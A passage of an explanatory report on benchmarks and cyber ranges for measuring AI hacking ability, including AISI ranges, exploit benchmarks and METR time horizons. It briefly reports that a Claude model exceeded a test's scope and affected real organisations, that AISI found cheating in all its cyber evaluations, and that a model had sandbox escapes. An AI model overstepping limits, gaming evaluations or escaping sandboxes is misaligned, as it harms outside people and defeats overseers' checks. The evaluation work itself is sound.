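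By May, the strongest models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure. AISI estimates that six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt under the same limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Yet GPT-5.5 had failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks, so the tasks it still sometimes failed were mostly shorter than these six.

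The July results cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In all four tiers, the strongest of these models, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

### Benchmarks built from known flaws

CyberGym is much larger than these suites, with 1,507 vulnerabilities already found and patched in real software. The agent receives a description of the flaw and must produce an input that makes the program crash. The grader then checks that the input crashes the unpatched version of the program but not the patched one, which is good evidence that the agent used the intended flaw.

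Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, although in April Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. It found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make it clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic reported that the best models can crash the program at least 95% of the time if any flaw counts. In September, Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its system cards.

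A crash shows only that a flaw exists and that an input can reach it. CVE-Bench, named after the public register of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, requires the agent to cause actual harm. It has 40 web applications with known vulnerabilities, and an agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as gaining access to protected files. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues gave 12.5% as the best result. This probably understates what models could do even then, since the same table had an outdated score for Cybench. OpenAI runs a harder version with 34 of the applications, in which the agent sees neither the source code nor a description of the flaw, so its scores are not comparable with those from the original test.

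Contamination is also a risk here, because these flaws are public, usually along with their repairs. To avoid this, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, updated SCONE-bench, Anthropic's test on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), to use only flaws that became public after the training data of every tested model ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all of them within eight attempts each. The date restriction left 12 contracts, compared with 405 in the original benchmark.

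### Tests that developers now report

As the older benchmarks became too easy, developers moved to tests in which crashing a program earns little or no credit. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the four below. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench. A group led by the University of California, Berkeley, built ExploitGym with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic developed the other two, working on the Firefox test with Mozilla, the browser's maker.

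| Test | What the agent starts with | Size | Grading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and its repair | 41 flaws | Programs check 16 capabilities | Mythos 5.1: 11.80 of 16 on average |
| ExploitGym | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | 869 flaws (898 in May) | A hidden string, then a model as judge | Mythos Preview: 157 of 898 |
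| OSS-Fuzz | Fully updated open-source software and no hints | About 830 starting points in 228 projects | Five grades, from a crash to control of the program | Mythos 5.1: top grade on 17 targets |
| Firefox 147 | Known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine | 50 groups of crashes, five attempts each | No progress, partial control or a full exploit | Mythos 5.1: full exploit in 98.0% of attempts |

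Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has filters that block this kind of work. Anthropic has since released version 5.2 of both. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities.

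ExploitBench gives partial credit by grading 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to full control, which means running any code the agent chooses inside the browser engine. Programs do all the grading, and they repeat the harder checks under changed conditions so that an agent can't pass with a value it saw earlier. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the benchmark in July to test the Chinese model Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 didn't achieve full control with any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so with 20 on average.

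Mythos 5.1 achieved full control in 222 of 410 attempts. In half of the attempts, the scaffold prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. This raised its average only from 11.80 to 12.61 capabilities, so stopping early was not its main limitation.

ExploitGym covers a wider range of software, including the core of the Linux operating system. The agent must read a secret string stored somewhere it should not be able to reach. Agents sometimes get there through a different, perhaps easier, flaw than the intended one, so a model checks which flaw they used. In the May tests by Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview captured 226 strings within the two-hour limit, but only 157 through the intended flaw. In Anthropic's September runs, the model under test was also the judge. Anthropic says the judging method had agreed with experts' reviews of earlier attempts, but a separate judge would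 be more convincing.

The highest possible score is also unclear. The benchmark's builders told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the 898 flaws, or about 27% of those that Epoch AI treats as fully exploitable. The May runs also turned off standard security protections that ExploitBench leaves on, so the targets were easier to exploit than normally protected software.

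OSS-Fuzz is the only test of the four in which the agent has to find the flaw itself. Anthropic's recent models do this almost equally well, with Mythos 5.1 finding at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Claude Opus 5 in 79.4%. They differ in what they can do with a flaw. Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade 17 times, Mythos 5 13 times and Opus 5 four times. The models may have stopped improving at finding flaws, or some of the remaining programs may have no flaws left to find.

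In the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98%. The test environment lacks the browser's outer layers of protection, so this score doesn't measure the chance of breaking into Firefox with those protections in place. The attempts also share the same set of crashes. The agent can look through them all and choose the most promising, so a few easy flaws could account for most of the successes. *Firefox 147*, another part of the online summary, reports that in Anthropic's April results, removing the two easiest flaws left Mythos Preview with some success in 85.2% of attempts but a full exploit in only 4.4%. The 98% figure, from September, is for the full set of flaws.

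FrontierCyber, a newer benchmark from the security company Irregular, uses current products instead of old flaws. Its 226 challenges involve software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. Each has an objective that the grader can verify, but nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a route in advance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests done in cooperation with OpenAI, in which GPT-6 Astra completed 86 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 34. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" group. The predicted difficulty is only a rough guide, since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

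Using current products largely avoids contamination, because some of the flaws were unknown to anyone before the test. But the benchmark is hard to keep constant, because Irregular reports new flaws to the software's maintainers, who will presumably fix them. A later model would then face a harder version of the challenge, so Irregular compared the two models it tested on the same snapshot of the benchmark.

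### Tests of defensive work

To check a repair, a grader first repeats the original attack, which must now fail. It then runs ordinary tests to check that the software still works. Suppose the library's loan program crashes whenever a borrower's name is longer than 30 letters. An agent could prevent the crash by rejecting all long names, but then some borrowers could not register. This repair would pass the security check, and only a test with a long, genuine name would reveal the problem. Zhuo and colleagues criticise existing repair benchmarks for including too few tests of normal use and too few types of flaw.

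*BountyBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests attack and defence on the same flaws. It uses 40 vulnerabilities from 25 real systems, all of which had earned researchers a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw. An agent must find a flaw without being told what it is, exploit one from a description, or repair one. A repair counts if the known exploit stops working and the software still passes its other tests. In 2025, the best agent at each task scored 12.5% for finding, 67.5% for exploiting and 90% for repairing. Since all three tasks use the same flaws, the differences in score can't come from one task having easier flaws. The models tested are now several generations old, so their scores are of little use for judging current ones.

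Scores on other repair benchmarks are much lower. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues listed 22.3% as the best result on SEC-bench. The software-security company Endor Labs tests whether agents can fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it, and reports separate scores for function and security. Claude Fable 5, using Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, scored 59.8% for function and 19.0% for security. Fable's safeguards may have contributed to the low security score, since Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 blocked significantly more defensive coding than those on Fable 5.1. Even so, the gap shows why a repair benchmark should publish both scores, since code can easily pass its ordinary tests and still be unsafe.

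Microsoft's CTI-REALM, the only defensive benchmark in Epoch AI's collection, tests a separate part of defence, detection. An agent reads reports about known threats and writes rules that search computer logs for signs of them. The score, from 0 to 1, depends on how well the rules work. Of the public benchmarks described here, CTI-REALM is the closest to the daily work of a security team, and BountyBench has the best design for testing repairs.

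Defenders also lose time to false alarms, which a benchmark can't measure if every program in it has a flaw. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview's results on curl, a heavily audited data transfer tool, included one minor vulnerability and four false alarms.

### What a flag leaves out

Flags make grading easy and objective, but they don't show how the agent got them. An agent that would have set off hundreds of security alerts gets the same score as one that would have gone unnoticed.

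Irregular has a separate group of tasks for evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on single-skill tasks in network attack and in vulnerability research, but 52% on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% on evasion, so Astra was hardly better at it despite being clearly better at breaking in. The comparison is rough because the whole set has only 22 tasks across the three areas.

A puzzle also requires little judgement about what to attack or when to stop. The agent knows a solution exists, and the builder has already decided which target is permitted. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*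 (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team discovered the problem after noticing unusual data transfers. Checking the flags would not have revealed it, and would not reveal cheating either. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

Finally, a typical capture-the-flag task has no active defenders. On a defended network, staff or monitoring software might notice the agent, cut off its access and fix the flaw it was using, forcing it to find another way in. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Even AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders in the tests it published up to July 2026, though AISI said in May that it was adding them.

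## Simulated networks that test whole sequences of steps

Companies built cyber ranges (simulated computer networks) to train human security staff long before anyone tested language models on them. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the institute decided to build its own.

A typical capture-the-flag task runs on a few Linux containers that can all reach one another, so an agent soon sees everything. A company's network has both Windows and Linux machines, firewalls between departments, and many machines that are useless to an attacker. Much of an attacker's work there is exploring, giving up on dead ends, and using what they learned on one machine to get into another. Ghanem considers this work too boring for contest players, but thinks the important differences between humans and models probably lie there.

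Suppose the library from the earlier example has a public catalogue terminal, a staff network and a separate server with the loan records. An agent that starts at the terminal has to get into the staff network before it can reach the records, and it may need information it saw at the terminal to do so. On a range, the agent has to work out which machine to target next. Three separate puzzles could test the same skills, but each would start the agent in the right place with the right information.

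Ranges take a lot of work to build. AISI runs its ranges as groups of virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on its own servers, which lets it use any operating system and control every connection. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small company. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections (subnets). The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, and the best models were still improving at that limit. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

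Because the steps form a chain, AISI can give partial credit by counting how many an agent completes. It also marks nine milestones, the last of which, according to The Decoder, is full takeover. Tracking partial progress gives much more information than a flag. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model completed 22 steps on average and reached the end in three of its ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

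The average can still mislead, because a model that always stopped at step 22 would average the same without ever completing the takeover. Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps and about four fifths of its lead over Opus 4.6. Its other seven attempts averaged only about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average.

The steps also vary in difficulty. "Cooling Tower", AISI's other range from that period, simulates an attack on an industrial control system of the kind that runs a factory or power station. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but models took longer to complete it. A tester building this kind of range may have to imitate the controller hardware and check whether the agent changed what the equipment does. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing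 part of "Cooling Tower" and failed to complete the range, so AISI warned that the failure was not necessarily evidence of weakness on industrial systems.

### What ten attempts can show

At the end of April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared this with Mythos Preview's three and described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good at finding and exploiting software bugs. In May, AISI published new results for both models, using a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 now had three successful attempts, and AISI did not explain the change. The newer Mythos Preview had six and was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower".

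| Range | Model | Complete attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, April | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

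The last column is a calculation from the counts. It gives the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with each result. For *x* complete attempts out of *n*, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, contains every rate *p* for which

|x/n − p| ≤ 1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model's true success rate is 10.8%, the standard error over ten attempts is 9.8 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 19.2 points. An observed rate of 30% is 19.2 points above 10.8%, so 10.8% is the lower end of the 95% interval for three successes in ten. The same calculation for a true rate above 30% gives an upper end of 60.3%.

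The April results therefore don't justify ranking one model above the other. If both had a true success rate of 25%, their numbers of successes in ten attempts would differ about 79% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 20% and 30%, a tester would need about 290 attempts with each model. AISI's runs with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 per attempt, and at that price the test would cost about $25,000 per model.

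Even the rise from three to six is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that its estimates can change with a later version of the same model, which is one reason testers who use different checkpoints may disagree.

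Even in a small sample, one complete attempt shows that a model can get through the whole chain without help. For a government assessing risk, this may matter more than whether the success rate is 20% or 30%. But all ten attempts are on the same network, so more attempts there wouldn't show how the model would do on a different company's network.

### Open-weight models and stalled attempts

In July, AISI published results for two open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got about as far on "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models at release. AISI's other ranges gave broadly similar results.

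On AISI's single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind. The larger gap on ranges might mean open-weight models are worse at long sequences than at separate skills. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has many single-skill tasks and few ranges. It also can't tell from the step counts why an agent stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the security skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of what it had found.

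The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help if the model failed at random, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

AISI planned to test Kimi K3 the same way. It says its later joint assessment with CAISI found that Kimi K3 also trailed the leading closed American models on security work.

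### Testing on more than one network

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) partly solves the problem of relying on a single network. It presents eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total, or about 20 each, which makes them roughly the size of "The Last Ones". They contain software a company might really use, such as internal wikis and AI applications, as well as services with no planted weakness. A separate set of 110 flaws in 15 web applications tests the initial break-in, which "The Last Ones" omits.

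The best of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, succeeded on 31.7% of the internal-network tasks and 16.1% of the web tasks. A program checks each claimed success against evidence from the running machines. Liu and colleagues appear to count each internal machine as a task, since their 266 tasks are the sum of 110 flaws and 156 machines. If so, 31.7% is about 49 machines, and the score doesn't show how many of the eight networks the agent took over completely.

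Testers can also run the benchmark with three levels of help, which gives some indication of why agents stall. At the lowest level, the agent receives only the address of its entry point. The next level adds a map of the network, and the highest adds the specific flaws and some hints. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's score on the internal networks rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. Finding the right machine and flaw was evidently only part of the difficulty, because the agent still failed on more than half of the tasks after being told where to look. On the web tasks, hints doubled the score to 33.0%, which suggests that finding the flaws was a larger part of the problem there.

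Anyone can download the networks and the testing software, whereas all the scenarios in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* are private. Irregular starts from a real security incident, works out what choices the attackers faced, and builds a new network on which an agent faces similar ones. It represents these choices as an attack tree, a diagram showing the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires.

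Irregular uses the tree to test agents at three levels. A task is one step, a path is a sequence of steps along one branch, and a campaign is the whole operation with several possible routes. An agent that passes the separate tasks but fails the path probably has trouble connecting them. Irregular also records whether an agent chose a wrong branch or made a plan that led to a dead end. Irregular acknowledges that its measures of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

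Irregular and OpenAI used the benchmark to test GPT-5.5, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. OpenAI also has its own cyber range, and its GPT-5.5 system card covers both that range and outside tests by Irregular, CAISI and AISI.

To make the difficulty of such scenarios easier to judge, Irregular published a scoring system in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*. Before any model attempts a scenario, its authors rate each step from 0 to 10 on five skills, including finding information, exploiting flaws and avoiding detection. They then combine the ratings for a step:

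step score = ln( e^c₁ + … + e^c₅ − 4 )

where c₁ to c₅ are the five ratings. The hardest skill dominates. A step rated 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for avoiding detection and 0 for everything else scores 3.2. Irregular combines the step scores into a scenario score in the same way, and adds up to two points for the difficulty of planning the whole operation.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step scenario based on the methods of a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scores 3.4, which Irregular considers manageable for a newcomer to security research. The whole scenario scores 5.4, a level that usually requires an experienced researcher. The formula guarantees this increase, so the scores aren't evidence that a long operation is harder than any of its parts. Ten equally hard steps always score about two points more than one of them, except when the steps are very easy. The ratings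 are also judgements about difficulty for people, and different steps may be hard for a model.

The scores for each step are probably more useful than the total. If testers had them for "The Last Ones", they could see whether GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 because the next step was unusually hard.

### Hardened networks and active defenders

Nobody defended "The Last Ones" or "Cooling Tower", so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. A model that completes all 32 steps in 30% of attempts could do far worse if a defender disconnected it at step 5.

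Some newer ranges have defences. A few of the AgentCyberRange networks include protective software and honeypots, decoys set up to reveal intruders. Liu and colleagues report that agents triggered honeypots and left warning signs, but also adapted some of their attacks to get past the protective software. CyScenarioBench has monitoring tools that respond to the agent's actions, and simulated employees who vary in how suspicious they are.

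AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder than its earlier ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The network represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agent has to gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by recovering a specific credential.

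*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The samples are large enough to support a clear conclusion, since the lower end of the 95% interval for the success rate is 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 74% for GPT-6 Astra, assuming the latter's unfinished attempts should not count as failures.

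The success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI spent five months building the range, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to last much longer.

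Without a planted route, the test is more realistic, but partial progress is harder to score because the builders have no fixed list of steps to count. Failure is also harder to interpret, because the network may have no way in. The Astra results rule out that explanation here, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures reflect a limit of the model in that test setup.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company network. It had automated protection on individual machines, but no security team and no person or AI responding to alerts. AISI runs its ranges in nested virtual machines, which give it control over them, but it had to turn off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well there. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The designers had intended the agent to take over the outer machines before reaching the protected internal systems, but a mistake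 in the router's settings let it skip that step. Real networks contain mistakes too, but this one meant that AISI did not test the full sequence it had planned.

It is less clear whether the network's other differences from most companies' networks helped or hurt the agent. The network was small, had no real users or neglected old systems, and used no cloud services. Old systems often give attackers an easier way in, while cloud services would have presented different defences. AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off, so the results don't apply to public use.

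Irregular had concluded from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra could not breach fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy, with its missing updates and faulty router, was not fully hardened. The tests also used different targets and setups, so the Zero Energy result doesn't establish how the model would perform against the products Irregular tested.

The obvious next step is to put skilled defenders on the network. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues called for this in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026), after finding that current agents could easily solve puzzles that people with 2025 chatbots had struggled with. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that succeeds half the time against one team may fail every time against a better one, so anyone publishing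 a score would need to describe the defenders as carefully as the network. Defenders may also learn from earlier attempts, so repeated attempts against the same team might not test the agent under the same conditions.

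## Suites timed against human experts

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and scores each agent by its 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent would succeed half the time. AISI also estimates how long "The Last Ones" would take a human expert, but that estimate doesn't affect a model's score.

A result in hours is easier to grasp than a percentage on an unfamiliar benchmark, and METR's chart of horizons over time has become well known outside the field. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with helping to start a campaign to slow AI development whose supporters include Senator Bernie Sanders. Errors in METR's method therefore matter more than errors in most benchmarks.

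### From task times to a horizon

The tasks METR uses come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program grades each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation measures how long the tasks take by hiring professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, giving them mostly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asking them to work as quickly as possible. Nguyen and Fithian say there are usually about four human attempts per task.

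METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which gives less weight to an unusually slow person than an ordinary average does. If three programmers finished the library task in 8, 16 and 32 hours, its length would be 16 hours (the cube root of 8 × 16 × 32), compared with an ordinary average of 18.7. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used a figure from an expert.

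Before the main test, METR tries each new model on a small development set, chooses a scaffold and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on every task in the test set, with limits on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating, and METR changes the scores where necessary. The runs take about a day in theory, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the testing system breaks down or tasks need repairs.

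The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. METR fits *b* and *h* to the agent's results. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so ten variants of one puzzle count about as much as three unrelated tasks.

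In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average value of *b* on the original tasks is roughly 0.6. Suppose an agent with that slope has a 50% horizon of 10 hours. At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1, so *b* times the number of doublings between the two horizons must equal ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and halving 10 hours 2.3 times leaves about 2 hours. The same formula gives the other rows:

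| Time a human needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 47 minutes | 90% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

This agent would have a 40% chance of completing the library task, which takes a human expert two eight-hour working days. The first row helps to explain why METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

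In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main designers, responded to common misreadings of time horizons. A ten-hour horizon means that an agent can replace ten hours of human work with a 50% success rate, not that it can work alone for ten hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people do.

A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 1.5 and 3 hours, when the model's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer therefore can't tell from the horizon whether GPT-5 will complete a particular job of that length.

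A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could do them in parallel.

### The first suite and its successor

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, but steady doubling fitted the data much better.

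METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, describes the second version, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, a grader had errors or the task was too easy to cheat on. The table compares both suites with AISI's security suite.

| Suite | Tasks | Tasks of 8 hours or more | Long tasks timed with people | Estimated doubling time |
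|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 170 | 14 | 6 | 7 months, from 2019 |
| METR 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | 31 | 5 | 4.3 months, from 2023 |
| AISI, spring 2026 | 95 | 6 | "a few" timings | 4.7 months, from late 2024 |

The doubling times cover different periods, and METR's also changed because the tasks did.

METR more than doubled its number of long tasks, to 31, but it timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the other 26 would take people. The extra tasks still made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times.

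In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, and it had very few long tasks left that the model usually failed. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR could therefore rule out a horizon of two hours but could barely distinguish 20 hours from 60.

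By April, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this suite.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Timing two attempts at each task would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. Four attempts per task, METR's usual number, would double both figures.

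### The November 2026 update

On November 20, METR published results on a harder set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

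Human time is still the measure of difficulty, but the lengths of the new tasks depend partly on estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says the added tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. An error in those estimates would also make the horizon wrong. If people needed half as long for every task as METR assumed, a horizon of 27 hours would become 13.5 hours.

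The 27-hour figure is below the trend projected from Opus 4.6's estimate. A 12-hour horizon in February that doubled every 3.6 months would have passed 50 hours by November. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks and the interval for Opus 4.6 was very wide.

Changes to the tasks make it hard to judge forecasts. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called the January forecasts for software much too conservative. METR's figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, but the same models might have scored far higher on the old tasks.

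Kinniment and colleagues calculate a second measure, MCI, and describe its method in an appendix. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) compares MCI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Neither shows a break in its trend, but OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, do. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, in a note that it says has had less review than its usual research. If the hypothesis is right, a sudden improvement in predicting text need not produce an equally sudden improvement in completing tasks.

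The update also has open-ended tasks that an automatic grader can't score. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models did better on coding and optimisation tasks, where they usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR had tested. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too.

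Designing a good test is part of AI research, so these failures bear on how much of that research agents could take over. They don't lower the 27-hour figure, because it covers only tasks with checkable answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned claims of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. He said a fuller understanding would need much more research.

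### Security tasks at a fixed budget

AISI calculates horizons from its suite of single-skill security tasks, with 80% success as its main threshold. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. METR's much longer headline figures are for 50% success, so the two aren't directly comparable. If the slope of 0.6 also applied to security tasks, Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon would be about 80 minutes.

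AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, both of which lower scores. It accepts this because a fixed setup lets it compare models from different years, and because without the token limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the six longest tasks, which take up to 12 hours. It acknowledges that a larger sample might contain long tasks on which models do better or worse, and that this would change the estimated horizons.

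In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. The new figure changes little when any one model is left out, ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 months. But this check can't detect a fault that affects all the models' results, such as six long tasks being unusually easy.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February trend predicted. AISI said it could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. Both models had solved nearly all the tasks in the suite, so the suite could not measure how large the jump was.

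AISI calculated a comparable doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, using 80% success and models since late 2024. The agreement between the two estimates is fairly good evidence that the pace is not specific to one set of tasks. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because METR's suite also contains security tasks and both organisations mostly test self-contained problems with a clear answer.

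### Errors in the human times

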